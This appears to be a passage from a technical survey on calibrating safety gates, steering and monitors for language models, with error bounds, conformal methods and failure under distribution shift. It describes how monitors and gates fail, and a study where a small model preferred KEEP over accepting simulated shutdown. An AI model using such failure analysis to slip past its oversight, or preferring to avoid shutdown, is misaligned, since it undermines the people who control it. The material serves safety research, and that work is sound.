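With the published margin, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that a useless candidate has at most a 15% chance of passing. With ten candidates, it gives no useful guarantee. The real risk is usually much lower, because steering changes only some answers, so the difference varies less than the inequality allows for. By a normal approximation, the published margin still gives 99% confidence with ten candidates if steering changes the correctness of no more than about 40% of answers.

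Doubling the margin would be safe but stricter than necessary. Hedström and colleagues allow any valid bound, and a sign test, which uses only the answers that changed, is often much more sensitive. Suppose that steering corrects 60 of 1,000 answers and spoils 20. The net gain of 4 percentage points is too small to pass even the published margin. But if steering were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, a result at least this favorable would occur less than once in 10,000 times, so the intervention passes the sign test even after a correction for ten candidates.

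They also suggest choosing $\alpha$ on one part of the calibration data and testing it on the rest, which removes the need to correct for several candidates. With Hoeffding's inequality and an even split, this gives a tighter bound only if $K$ is greater than $2/\delta$, which is 200 candidates at 99% confidence. With ten candidates, the smaller test set loosens the bound more than the correction would.

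### What MERA achieved

Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The five tasks were answering yes/no questions about financial headlines, detecting spam, classifying the sentiment of financial text, and answering two sets of MMLU questions, one high-school and one professional. Each task had 210 or 250 calibration examples and the same number of test examples.

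They report results as steering performance impact (SPI). With $A$ for accuracy before steering and $\tilde{A}$ for accuracy after it,

$$\text{SPI} = \begin{cases} (\tilde{A} - A)/(1 - A) & \text{if accuracy rises} \\ (\tilde{A} - A)/A & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A score of 1 means steering made every answer correct, and −1 means it left none correct. A rise from 60% to 70% scores 0.25.

Six models, five tasks and two ways of reading the answer give 60 results. The table compares MERA with fixed steering along the weights of a logistic probe, and with the same weights under MERA's control:

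| Method | Gains | No change | Losses | Worst SPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic weights, fixed strength | 19 | 16 | 25 | −1.00 |
| Logistic weights, with MERA | 6 | 54 | 0 | 0.00 |
| MERA with its own probe | 24 | 34 | 2 | −0.01 |

MERA's best SPI was 0.87. Most of the results with no change are probably cases where MERA abstained. They are concentrated in the two MMLU tasks, where MERA changed accuracy in only 5 of 24 results. The two losses are tiny. However, the raw accuracy figures in the appendix disagree with the main results in places. They show accuracy falling by 1 to 4 points with MERA in three cases that the main results list as zero.

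MERA's 2-point gain on the sentiment questions with the instruction-tuned Gemma model is hard to reconcile with the published margin of 12.3 points for 250 examples. The model already answered 90% of the questions correctly, so even perfect steering could add only about 10 points, yet MERA still acted. The experiments may have used a smaller margin than the formula gives.

The largest gains also look less impressive next to a very simple baseline, which is to give the task's most common label every time:

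| Task and model | Accuracy without steering | With MERA | Always giving the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, Qwen instruction-tuned | 11% | 89% | 86% |
| Yes/no, Qwen instruction-tuned | 33% | 69% | 68% |
| Sentiment, Gemma base | 12% | 55% | 55% |
| Sentiment, Qwen instruction-tuned | 7% | 72% | 55% |
| MMLU high school, Llama instruction-tuned | 20% | 46% | 31% |

On the yes/no questions, all six models ended between 66% and 69%, and always answering "no" would score about 68%. Much of MERA's benefit there may have come from pushing the models towards the more common answer, though this can't explain the gains in the last two rows. A safety gate has the same weakness if most of its calibration examples are harmful, because an intervention that made the model refuse everything would pass. The developer should therefore also compare the intervention with always giving the same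 response.

Calibration took between 10 minutes and an hour per model and task. With ten candidates and 250 examples, it needs 2,500 steered runs and 250 unsteered ones. In use, steering adds one vector addition per layer and token, which is negligible.

The evidence covers classification tasks in which one token determines whether the answer is right. Hedström and colleagues point out that linear probes may miss more complicated relations between activations and errors. The guarantee applies only to average accuracy on the calibrated task, so steering can still make individual answers worse or weaken other abilities. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes the graded gate DSAS, gives some evidence that other abilities can suffer. It used MERA's shift to reduce toxic text and varied $\alpha$ by hand. On Gemma 2 2B, MERA roughly matched one DSAS variant, but elsewhere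 it lost more MMLU accuracy than every DSAS variant for the same reduction in toxicity.

### Calibrating when harm is rare

MERA's test would almost never switch on a safety intervention if the calibration set were a random sample of traffic. In the running example, 0.1% of requests are harmful, so perfect steering could improve the share of good outcomes by at most 0.1 percentage points. The test would need about 15 million labelled requests to shrink its corrected margin to that size.

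It takes much less work to measure the benefit on harmful requests and the damage on harmless ones, then combine them using the real base rate. Suppose the gated intervention cuts harmful answers by 72 percentage points on 1,000 harmful requests, as it would if the gate opened on 90% of them and the push worked 80% of the time. The margin of error, corrected for comparing ten candidates, is 12.3 points, so the true benefit is at least about 60 points. Suppose the gate also opens on 100 of 10,000 harmless requests. At the same confidence, the binomial upper limit on the true rate of opening on harmless requests is about 1.4%.

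With the weights used earlier, the intervention prevents at least 60,000 units of harm per million requests and does at most 14,000 units of damage, even if every false opening does its full damage. The net benefit is therefore at least 46,000 units, and the best estimate is 62,010. If this lower limit were negative, the intervention should stay off.

### Trying the push before accepting it

Calibration shows that an intervention helps on average. A system can also test the intervention on the current input and discard the intervention if the result is unsatisfactory. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) does this for simulated decisions about shutting down a process. The model chooses between STOP, which accepts the shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. These choices are answers to a test question and don't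 show whether the model has any wish to keep running.

A classifier reads activations from three layers and estimates whether the prompt concerns a shutdown. The steering direction comes from gradients, which show how small changes to the activation at one layer would alter the model's preference for KEEP over STOP. Davaripour averaged these gradients over 24 training scenarios. The policy then works as follows:

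1. If the classifier's probability is below 0.45, or the model already prefers STOP, leave the model alone.
2. Otherwise, push against the KEEP direction by 1% of the activation's length, then 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%.
3. Accept the first push that changes the preferred answer to STOP, lowers the probability of KEEP, and keeps enough probability on the two valid answers. Their total must be at least 0.5 and must not fall by more than 0.02.
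4. If no push meets all three conditions, use the original answer.

The third condition rejects pushes that appear to work only because they have disrupted the model's output. Davaripour chose this policy from 160 candidates on training data and then tested it on other families of scenarios, with the two answers in both orders:

| | Validation | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown scenarios detected | 34 of 40 | 72 of 96 |
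| Detected cases where the model preferred KEEP | 39 | 84 |
| Changed to STOP | 2 | 2 |
| Unrelated scenarios wrongly flagged | 4 of 40 | 8 of 96 |
| Decisions changed on unrelated scenarios | 0 | 0 |

The policy caused no visible damage but succeeded in only four cases. In all four, the model already preferred STOP when the answers appeared in the other order, so the intervention probably changed decisions that were already close. Davaripour also notes that the method gets several attempts at each input, so only a baseline with the same number of attempts could show how much the direction itself contributes.

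The lack of damage is weak evidence that the policy is safe. Only 12 unrelated scenarios got past the classifier, so the acceptance conditions had few chances to fail. Those scenarios also had no KEEP or STOP answers, so it isn't clear how a policy that accepts only changes from KEEP to STOP could have changed their answers.

### Adding layers only while they help

The adaptive-depth gate by Nelwan and Wicaksono is the one described earlier that steers one more layer at a time while this makes a predicted answer more likely. A small model ranks the layers by how useful steering them should be, and the gate adds them in that order. After each addition, it runs a short steered pass and stops if any of these holds:

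- The new layer raises the probability of the predicted answer by less than 0.1 points.
- "Yes" and "no" together have less than 30% of the probability.
- Their combined probability has fallen by more than 30 points since the previous step.

It then uses whichever number of layers raised the predicted answer's probability most, excluding any number that triggered the second or third rule. The limit is five layers if the model already gives the predicted answer a probability of at least 50%, and three otherwise. The first rule stopped the search on 86% of inputs, and the other two on fewer than 2%.

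On questions with room for improvement, steering the three top-ranked layers achieved 93% of the best possible gain from three layers in Llama 3 8B and 65% in Aya Expanse 8B. The gate kept essentially all of this gain while steering fewer layers, an average of 2.6 in Llama and 1.8 in Aya.

Nelwan and Wicaksono also simulated other stopping rules on the same 2,400 test cases. They asked the steered model to explain each answer and measured the perplexity of the explanation. A collapse is a rise of more than 100:

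| Rule | Average layers steered | Gain in probability of the right answer | Average rise in perplexity | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always three layers | 3.00 | 8.6 points | 3.2 | 5 |
| Adaptive gate | 2.14 | 8.9 points | 2.8 | 3 |
| Whichever depth most favours the predicted answer | 3.12 | 9.1 points | 4.7 | 8 |
| Also checking the perplexity of generated text | 3.12 | 9.1 points | 1.9 | 0 |

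The third rule optimized most strongly for the predicted answer and caused the most collapses. Checking the generated text avoided every collapse but requires the system to write a full explanation at each depth. The adaptive gate needs at most five short steered passes, plus one unsteered pass and one pass to encode the prompt.

### Whether the push worked and whether it was right

Both methods check that a push has produced the intended answer, but they can't check whether that answer was the right one to aim for. Davaripour's policy assumes that STOP is always correct, and the adaptive-depth gate relies on a prediction that is occasionally wrong, although those errors did little damage. If a refusal gate opened on a harmless request, the push would pass a similar check as soon as the model refused, and the user would lose a good answer.

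A safety system therefore needs to check answers with something other than the probe that triggered the intervention, such as the verifier suggested earlier for comparing steered and unsteered answers. Steering may lower the probe's score without improving the answer. Goel and colleagues did use the same probe, to choose among several sampled continuations. On Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed four answers and made none worse, but four cases are too few to show that the method is safe, and it took about ten times as much compute to run the model.

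Trial pushes take much less computation if they run only after the gate opens. In the running example, the gate opens on 10,890 of a million requests, so five trials for each would add at most 54,450 short passes. Writing two full answers for each of those requests would add 10,890 responses, about 1% more than the service already writes, plus the computation for the judge. The affected users would have to wait for both answers and the verdict.

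An input-level check also changes the intervention's overall effect. It may reject harmful pushes, but it may also reject useful ones, as Davaripour's policy probably did in many cases. The developer should therefore measure outcomes on the calibration set with the check included, and leave both the intervention and the check off if together they don't beat the unmodified model.

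## Limiting false interventions over a whole response

A gate that checks every token needs an error limit for the whole response. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of a false opening, as assumed earlier, the gate would open falsely in 39% of 500-token responses, or about 393,000 of the 999,000 harmless requests in the running example. Dividing a 1% cap among 500 tokens would keep the whole response within the limit, but each token would be allowed only a 0.002% chance of a false opening, and the gate would miss many more cases where it should open.

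*Kelp* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a response as the model writes it, and warns that false-positive rates may be high when one wrongly flagged token is enough to stop a response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a monitor that acts on two flagged tokens, or on one if its score is very high. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, two neighbouring false flags would appear in only about 0.05% of 500-token responses. But neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so their errors aren't independent, and a developer still has to measure the false-positive rate on complete responses.

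### Rejecting tokens by their value

Value-filtered decoding, the method by Einbinder and colleagues that filters the model's next words, comes with a limit for the whole response. The value it uses is the chance of a safe ending if the unmodified model continues from the text so far:

$$V_t = P(\text{safe} \mid \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

The system draws a token $y_t$ as usual. If the value is then below the threshold $c$, it draws up to 39 more candidates and keeps the first that meets the threshold.

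The current value is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the current value is at least $c$, at least one next token must lead to a value of at least $c$ and pass the filter. Removing the tokens that lead to values below $c$ cannot lower the average, so if the values are exact, the filter never makes responses less safe on average.

A false intervention happens when the filter rejects a token in a response that would have ended safely.

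### Bounding false interventions for any length

Suppose that the unmodified model answers one prompt 1,000 times, 900 of the answers are safe, and the threshold is $c = 0.1$. When a response's value first falls below 0.1, it has less than a one in ten chance of ending safely, so fewer than one in ten of the responses that cross the threshold will end safely. Even if all 100 unsafe responses cross it, only about 11 safe ones can, which is 1.2% of the 900.

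Einbinder and colleagues prove this with a likelihood ratio. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers the prompt safely, and compare how likely the text so far is among unsafe and safe responses:

$$S_t = \frac{P(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid \text{safe})} = \frac{1 - V_t}{V_t} \cdot \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The second form follows from Bayes' rule. The ratio starts at 1, because $V_0 = p$. Now take a response that will end safely. Its next token $y$ has probability $P_{\text{safe}}(y)$, so the expected value of the next ratio is

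$$\sum_y P_{\text{safe}}(y) \, S_t \, \frac{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y)}{P_{\text{safe}}(y)} = S_t \sum_y P_{\text{unsafe}}(y) = S_t.$$

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality (1939), a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever reaching $k$. A gambler who starts with 1, can't go into debt, and stops on reaching $k$ still has 1 on average, so they can reach $k$ at most one time in $k$.

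The value falls below $c$ exactly when $S_t$ exceeds $\frac{1-c}{c} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$. Using this as $k$ gives

$$P(V_t < c \text{ at some } t \mid \text{safe}) \le \frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, $k$ is 81 and the limit is $1/81$, or about 1.2%. The length of the response doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for 50 tokens and 5,000.

For a mixture of prompts, Einbinder and colleagues average $(1-p)/p$ over the prompts behind safe responses. This average works out to the overall ratio of unsafe to safe responses, so a developer needs only the share of all responses that are unsafe:

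| Share of responses that are unsafe | Limit with $c = 0.1$ | Limit with $c = 0.5$ | Limit with $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 11% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

If unsafe responses are rare, a filter with exact values can have a very high threshold and still leave nearly all safe responses alone. It would also eventually act on every unsafe response, because a complete unsafe response has a value of zero. But it might act only near the end, after the user has read the harmful part.

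### When the values are only estimates

In practice the values come from a classifier. Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network on the model's activations, using 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled responses each. The network ranked responses well, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.96 in each quarter of the response. But its probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, which is larger than a threshold of 0.1 itself.

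The proof fails with such estimates because the ratio computed from them is no longer a martingale. At each token, a classifier that is sometimes too pessimistic may push the value of a safe response below $c$.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that combines an estimated likelihood ratio with Ville's threshold. On a Mistral model's solutions to mathematics problems, the monitor's false alarm rate exceeded the limit when the limit was 5% or 10%.

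Making the probability at each step more accurate doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) studied agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps, and used a second model to estimate the chance of success after each step. On one set of questions, they stopped an agent whenever this estimate fell below 0.4, hoping to stop at most 40% of the runs that would have succeeded, but they stopped 60% of them. Recalibrating the estimates still didn't keep false alarms within the limit, because calibration at each step doesn't control how often the lowest estimate in a run falls below the threshold.

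### One score for each response

Calibrating on complete responses fixes this. A filter with threshold $c$ intervenes in a response exactly when the lowest estimated value in it is below $c$. The developer can therefore run the unmodified model on fresh prompts, keep the safe responses, and record only the lowest estimated value in each. The conformal procedure given earlier then applies as if the gate made one decision per response. With 199 safe responses and a 5% limit, $c$ is the tenth smallest of these minimums. The guarantee holds under the same conditions as before, even if the classifier is inaccurate.

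The limit still applies on average across responses. Long responses have more chances to reach a low value, so the filter may intervene on them far more often than on short ones.

Schirmer and colleagues calibrate a monitor the same way, and show that the method can limit missed alarms instead if the developer uses the minimums of unsafe responses. Sadhuka and colleagues apply the idea to the highest value of an estimated likelihood ratio, with a binomial correction that makes the limit hold with a stated confidence. The two groups disagree about whether the likelihood ratio improves enough on the raw scores to justify using it. With false alarms limited to 40% on the same set of questions, Sadhuka and colleagues caught 78% of failing runs with the ratio and 36% with the raw scores, although the raw scores stayed much further below the limit (12% false alarms against 31%). Schirmer and colleagues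 found that neither approach caught more in every test, and that a plain threshold on the raw scores raised alarms earlier. For a gate that acts while the user is reading, earlier alarms may justify catching somewhat fewer failures.

### What the filter gained

Einbinder and colleagues tested their filter with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on prompts from three public datasets, HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Without a filter, between 14% and 24% of responses were unsafe. They compared the filter with ordinary generation and three other methods that use the same value classifier:

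- ARGS adds a multiple of the value to each candidate token's probability and picks the highest total.
- Controlled decoding multiplies each probability by an exponential function of the value.
- CARDS accepts or rejects tokens at random, with a target value that rises during the response.

These three methods changed every response, while the filter left many unchanged. The share of safe responses the filter changed stayed close to each limit tested, from 5% to 85%. Its responses were also the most similar to the unmodified model's at a given level of safety, but they were not consistently more helpful.

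The table shows what different limits achieved on two of the datasets:

| Limit on false interventions | HH-RLHF: responses changed | HH-RLHF: harmless responses | BeaverTails: responses changed | BeaverTails: harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 84% | 0% | 86% |
| 5% | 17% | 83% | 15% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 36% | 89.5% | 31% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 56% | 93.5% | 52% | 90% |
| 65% | 69% | 96% | 69% | 92.5% |
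| 85% | 87% | 96% | 85% | 95% |

The standard errors on the shares of harmless responses are between 1.4 and 2.7 points, so the filter had no measurable benefit at the 5% limit. It clearly helped on both datasets only when the limit was at least 45%, which allows the filter to alter nearly half of the responses that were already safe.

The filter failed at 5% mainly because it made few unsafe responses safe, even though it acted on most of them. On HH-RLHF it changed 17% of responses. If the limit held, safe responses account for at most about 4 points of that, and the other 13 are unsafe responses, roughly four-fifths of all the unsafe ones. A likely reason so few became safe is that a strict limit forces a low threshold, and a replacement token only has to clear that threshold. If the threshold $c$ is 0.1, a token that leaves a 15% chance of a safe ending passes.

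Some changes made responses worse. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unmodified model declined and suggested safer projects. With the filter at a 25% limit, the model began to explain what the device consists of. The proof that filtering never reduces average safety assumes exact values, and even then individual responses can get worse.

A 5% limit would also be too loose for the running example, where it would allow 49,950 false interventions. Ordinary traffic would probably be easier than these datasets, since most harmless requests contain little that would lower the classifier's estimate. If so, the same limit would allow a higher threshold, but a developer would have to test this on their own traffic.

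### Noise, the judge and the fallback

Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the estimated values at every token. On HH-RLHF, 93.5% of responses were harmless without noise, and between 92.5% and 94.5% were harmless with it, even when the noise was twice as large as the normal variation in the values. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure fell from 93.5% to as low as 85%, still above the 76% without a filter. The filter did better than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons.

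These tests used limits of 45%, 65% and 85%, depending on the dataset, so they don't show that a filter with a strict limit is robust. They also measured harmlessness rather than false interventions. Independent noise at every token reduces the lowest value in a response, so a noisy filter with an unchanged threshold would probably interrupt more safe responses. Recalibrating with the noise included would restore the limit but lower the threshold.

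All the harmlessness figures come from a language model judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which also labelled the data used to train the value classifier. The classifier may have learned some of the judge's mistakes, which the judge would then count as successes. Einbinder and colleagues agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 responses, or 91%, after revising its instructions to improve agreement. That is reasonably good, but the remaining 9% is about as large as the 9.5-point gain on HH-RLHF. The limit on false interventions also depends on the judge, because it covers the responses that the judge labels safe.

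When all 40 candidates fail, the system uses the one with the highest estimated value, even though that value is below the threshold. With limits of 65% or less, this happened in fewer than 10% of responses. With an 85% limit on HH-RLHF, it happened in 68%, so the filter often failed to enforce its threshold. Drawing 80 candidates instead of 40 didn't help. For a safety gate, it may be better to stop the response or escalate it when no candidate passes.

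### After the first intervention

Until the filter rejects a token, the filtered and unfiltered models write the same text. Whether a first intervention occurs therefore depends only on what the unmodified model would have written, so developers can validly calibrate the chance of a first intervention on unmodified responses. The same holds for a gate that steers activations, if nothing alters the model before the gate first opens. The developer records the highest harmfulness score in each unsteered response to a harmless request and sets the threshold from those maximums.

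The guarantee doesn't cover anything after the gate first acts. It doesn't limit how many more times the gate opens or how much damage the interventions do, and it doesn't ensure that the finished response is safe. After the first intervention, the gate reads activations from a modified response, and the calibration set contained no modified responses.

This problem is milder for a filter than for activation steering. A filter changes the text, but the model still draws each token from its own distribution and computes its activations from the text as usual. Steering changes the activations themselves. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under assumptions meant to cover trained models, that adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. More unsteered responses would therefore never supply examples of them. The theorem doesn't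 determine how much a gate's score will change, so the developer has to measure this.

The intervention can raise or lower the score that controls it. If a linear probe with weights $w$ reads the same layer that the intervention modifies, adding $\lambda v$ to the activation changes the score by $\lambda (w \cdot v)$. If the gate opens above 0.8 and the score is 0.9, a push that adds 0.3 can keep the gate open after the reason for opening it has gone. A push that subtracts 0.3 can close the gate while the response is still heading towards harm. If the gate then opens and closes repeatedly, the model gets an irregular series of pushes that nobody tested.

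*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) also points out that small changes accumulate across layers and tokens and can lead to oversteering. It proposes modifying the model's stored representation of the prompt once, before the response begins. This avoids repeated changes, but the method can't adjust to anything that first appears in the response.

A developer can avoid much of the feedback by keeping a steering gate open for the rest of the response once it first opens. The monitor in *HaloGuard 2.0* similarly keeps a response flagged once it has flagged it. The gate can then make at most one false opening per response, which the calibration covers. However, a mistaken opening near the start affects almost everything that follows.

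The developer can also run the model a second time on the text so far, without steering, and compute the gate's score from those activations. This removes the vector's direct effect on the score, although the steered text itself may still be unusual. It also requires about twice as much computation while the gate is open. With either design, the developer should run the complete system on held-out prompts and measure the finished responses.

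### Conformal policy control

Recalibrating on responses from the gated system creates a loop, because the new data changes the threshold, which changes the responses used for the next calibration. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) call this feedback covariate shift in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. In this literature, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt. The policy in use depends on past data and determines the data that comes next.

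Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, deal with the shift by using the fact that the developer knows how the policy changed. They start with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose average loss is known to be acceptable, and a new policy $\pi_1$ that may be better but is untested. They limit how much more likely the new policy can make any response:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_1(a \mid x), \; \beta \, \pi_0(a \mid x)\big)$$

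A small $\beta$ gives the safe policy and a large one gives the new policy. Suppose that the safe policy refuses a request 1% of the time and the new one refuses it 90% of the time. With $\beta = 10$, the term for refusing is $\min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1$ and the term for answering is $\min(0.1, 9.9) = 0.1$. These are equal, so the combined policy refuses half of the time.

To choose $\beta$, Prinster and colleagues reweight the calibration data. In the example, the combined policy refuses 50 times as often as the safe one, so each refusal in the safe policy's data counts 50 times and each answer counts about half. A value of $\beta$ is acceptable if

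$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{w}_i \ell_i + \tilde{w}_{\max} B \le \alpha,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on calibration response $i$, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\tilde{w}_{\max}$ is a cautious weight for the next response. The weights add up to 1. If they are all equal, this is the rule for conformal risk control given earlier. The search starts with small values of $\beta$ and stops before the first one that fails.

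The expected loss is then at most $\alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ measures the relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one calibration example is replaced. With $B = 1$, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the limit is 6.9%.

This result holds only if the safe policy meets the target, the mix of prompts stays the same, and every response that is possible under one policy is possible under the others. It also requires exact weights, which involve a sum over every possible order of the data. Prinster and colleagues use an approximation in practice, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the version they ran. The theorem also limits the loss only on average. Guo and colleagues propose a better approximation and a limit that holds with a chosen probability, but only as the number of rounds grows large.

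The experiments support the method, but in settings other than language-model safety. In one, a small language model repeatedly proposed sequences in a simulated molecule-design task and learned from the results. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the design rules. The method kept the violation rate near the chosen limit. Limits above 60% also led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A safety gate would need much stricter limits.

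None of these experiments involved a steering gate, and the method would be awkward to apply to one. The unmodified model could serve as the safe policy if the loss is a needless refusal. But the limit on $\beta$ restricts the largest changes most, and a good refusal gate makes its largest changes on harmful requests. Suppose steering raises refusals from 0.1% to 1% on a harmless request and from 1% to 90% on a harmful one. A limit of $\beta = 10$ leaves needless refusals at 1% but cuts refusals of the harmful request from 90% to 50%.

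Prinster and colleagues' theorem also covers other control parameters if the probability of each response changes smoothly with them. A hard gate threshold does not meet this condition, because a response's probability can jump when the threshold crosses its score. Steering strength fits this condition better. A value filter also breaks the requirement that all policies allow the same responses, because it gives some responses a probability of zero. The developer can avoid this by mixing in a small share of unfiltered generation.

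## How the guarantee fails when the inputs change

A developer sets the threshold on last month's requests and applies it to next month's. The conformal guarantee covers next month only if its requests are exchangeable with the calibration set, and few services can promise that for long. But a change in the traffic rarely breaks every promise at once:

| What changes | Cap on false interventions | Cap on misses | Share of openings that are right |
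|---|---|---|---|
| The base rate | Holds | Holds | Changes |
| The kinds of harmless request | Can fail | Holds | Changes |
| The kinds of harmful request | Holds | Can fail | Changes |
| The model | Can fail | Can fail | Changes |
| The definition of harm | Can fail | Can fail | Changes |

### A changed base rate

A cap on the false-intervention rate concerns only harmless requests, so it still holds if the number of harmful requests changes, as long as each kind of request looks the same as before. But the share of the gate's openings that are right does depend on how common harmful requests are. In the running example with a false-intervention rate of 0.1%, that share is about 47%. If harmful requests become ten times rarer, the gate opens on 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, and the share drops to 8%.

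Both caps still hold, but the gate's net saving falls from 71,001 to about 6,200, and the likelihood ratio at which opening the gate breaks even rises from 12.5 to 125. A threshold that was right before the change is now probably too low.

A single cap on the overall error rate would not hold if the base rate of harmful requests changed. With a 1% false-intervention rate and a 10% missed-intervention rate, the gate is wrong on about 1% of all requests today, but it would be wrong on 1.9% if a wave of attacks made one request in ten harmful. This is another reason to calibrate on harmless and harmful requests separately.

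### New kinds of request

Heng and Soh use "covariate shift" to mean a change in the inputs that does not change the set of possible labels, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats is given paintings of cats. They point out that most tests of selective classifiers assume no shift.

For a gate, new kinds of harmless request break the cap on false interventions directly. Suppose the cap is 5%, and 10% of harmless traffic becomes a type that always opens the gate. The new rate is

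$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 14.5\%,$$

or about 145,000 false interventions per million requests instead of 50,000. Mathematics questions were a type like this for one of the CAST gates described earlier.

Detectors that read text instead of activations show how large the effect can be. *CyberCane* (2026) calibrated three phishing detectors to flag 1% of legitimate mail in older collections. On a collection from 2025, they flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate mail. Even with thresholds strict enough to flag no legitimate mail in the validation data, they flagged 9% to 14%. The paper's own system, calibrated to 1%, flagged 5.4%, which is better but more than five times the target. When the calibration and test mail came from the same collection, every method stayed close to 1%.

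A change of format alone can make a detector flag harmless inputs. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. One detector flagged 72% of harmless inputs when the testers wrapped them in JSON, a common data format, and 92% when they began with text that resembled an official instruction.

Kramár and colleagues built every test set for their Gemini probes to differ from the training data, so the error rates they report already reflect some shift. For example, the ordinary traffic came from a different Google product, and the probes never trained on very long inputs. These error rates are more credible than ones measured on held-out training data, but they cover only the shifts that Kramár and colleagues anticipated.

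New kinds of harmful request can push the missed-intervention rate above its guaranteed cap. If the gate never opens on a new type that makes up 10% of harmful requests, a 10% missed-intervention rate rises to 19%. Users may also reword their requests once they learn how the gate behaves. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies what guarantees remain when people alter inputs in response to the rule.

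### A changed model or a changed definition of harm

The scores can change even if the requests stay the same, because the gate reads the activations of a model that its developer will eventually update. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with a later release without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates this way, two of them on a second dataset as well.

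The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with its chat version. It at least doubled in two of the other nine tests and fell by more than half in one. Most of the models in that second group already had chat training before the update. The two groups also differed in how the model received the prompt, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

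The two most extreme cases went in opposite directions:

| | Mistral 7B, base to chat version | Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate after the update, relative to before | About 15 times as high | About a twentieth |
| Harmful prompts caught | 40% → 79% | 74% → 37% |
| AUROC | 0.917 → 0.911 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first case, the rate of false interventions rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, the gate in the running example would steer about 151,000 harmless requests, for a net loss of at least 71,000 even if it caught every harmful one. In the second case, the rate stayed well below the cap, so a developer who monitored only false interventions would have judged the update a success, even though it made the gate miss more than twice as many harmful prompts.

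AUROC barely moved in either case because it depends only on the order of the scores. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, adding 1.3 standard deviations to every score means that a threshold set to flag 1% of them now flags about 15%, without changing their order. So a probe can pass an AUROC check after an update even when its threshold is badly wrong. Steering also changes the activations, so the guarantee for a whole response holds only until the first intervention.

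A new definition of harm changes which decisions count as mistakes, even though the requests and scores stay the same. Llama Guard's list of hazards changed across successive releases, so Shire and Kim left those updates out of their main comparison. Suppose a service bans a topic that accounts for 1,000 of the million requests, and the gate opens on 1% of them, as it does on other harmless requests. The gate now misses 1,090 of 2,000 harmful requests, and its missed-intervention rate rises from 10% to about 55%. Relaxing a policy raises the false-intervention rate instead. If the service permits half of what it used to ban, the gate's 450 correct openings on those requests become false ones, raising a 0.1% false-intervention rate to about 0.145%.

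### A bound on the damage

There is a general limit on how far a change in harmless requests can push the false-intervention rate. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With $P$ for the old harmless requests and $Q$ for the new ones:

$$d_{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

For a fixed threshold $t$, "the score is above $t$" is one such event, so its probability under $Q$ exceeds its probability under $P$ by at most this distance. Averaging over calibration sets, the probability under $P$ is at most $\alpha$, and therefore

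$$Q(\text{gate opens}) \le \alpha + d_{TV}(P, Q).$$

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives the same argument for prediction sets. In the example where 10% of harmless traffic is of a new type, the distance is 0.1, so the bound is 15%, close to the true rate of 14.5%.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version in which every example may come from a different distribution and examples may depend on each other. For independent examples, the error rate exceeds $\alpha$ by at most twice the average distance between a calibration example and the new one. The factor of two appears because the proof swaps the new example with a calibration example, which changes the data in two places.

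The effect also appears in real data. Over two and a half years of Australian electricity records, conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the true value only 85.2% of the time. Shuffling the same records into random order, which makes them exchangeable, raised the figure to 89.9%. Only the order had changed, so the time trend caused nearly all of the shortfall.

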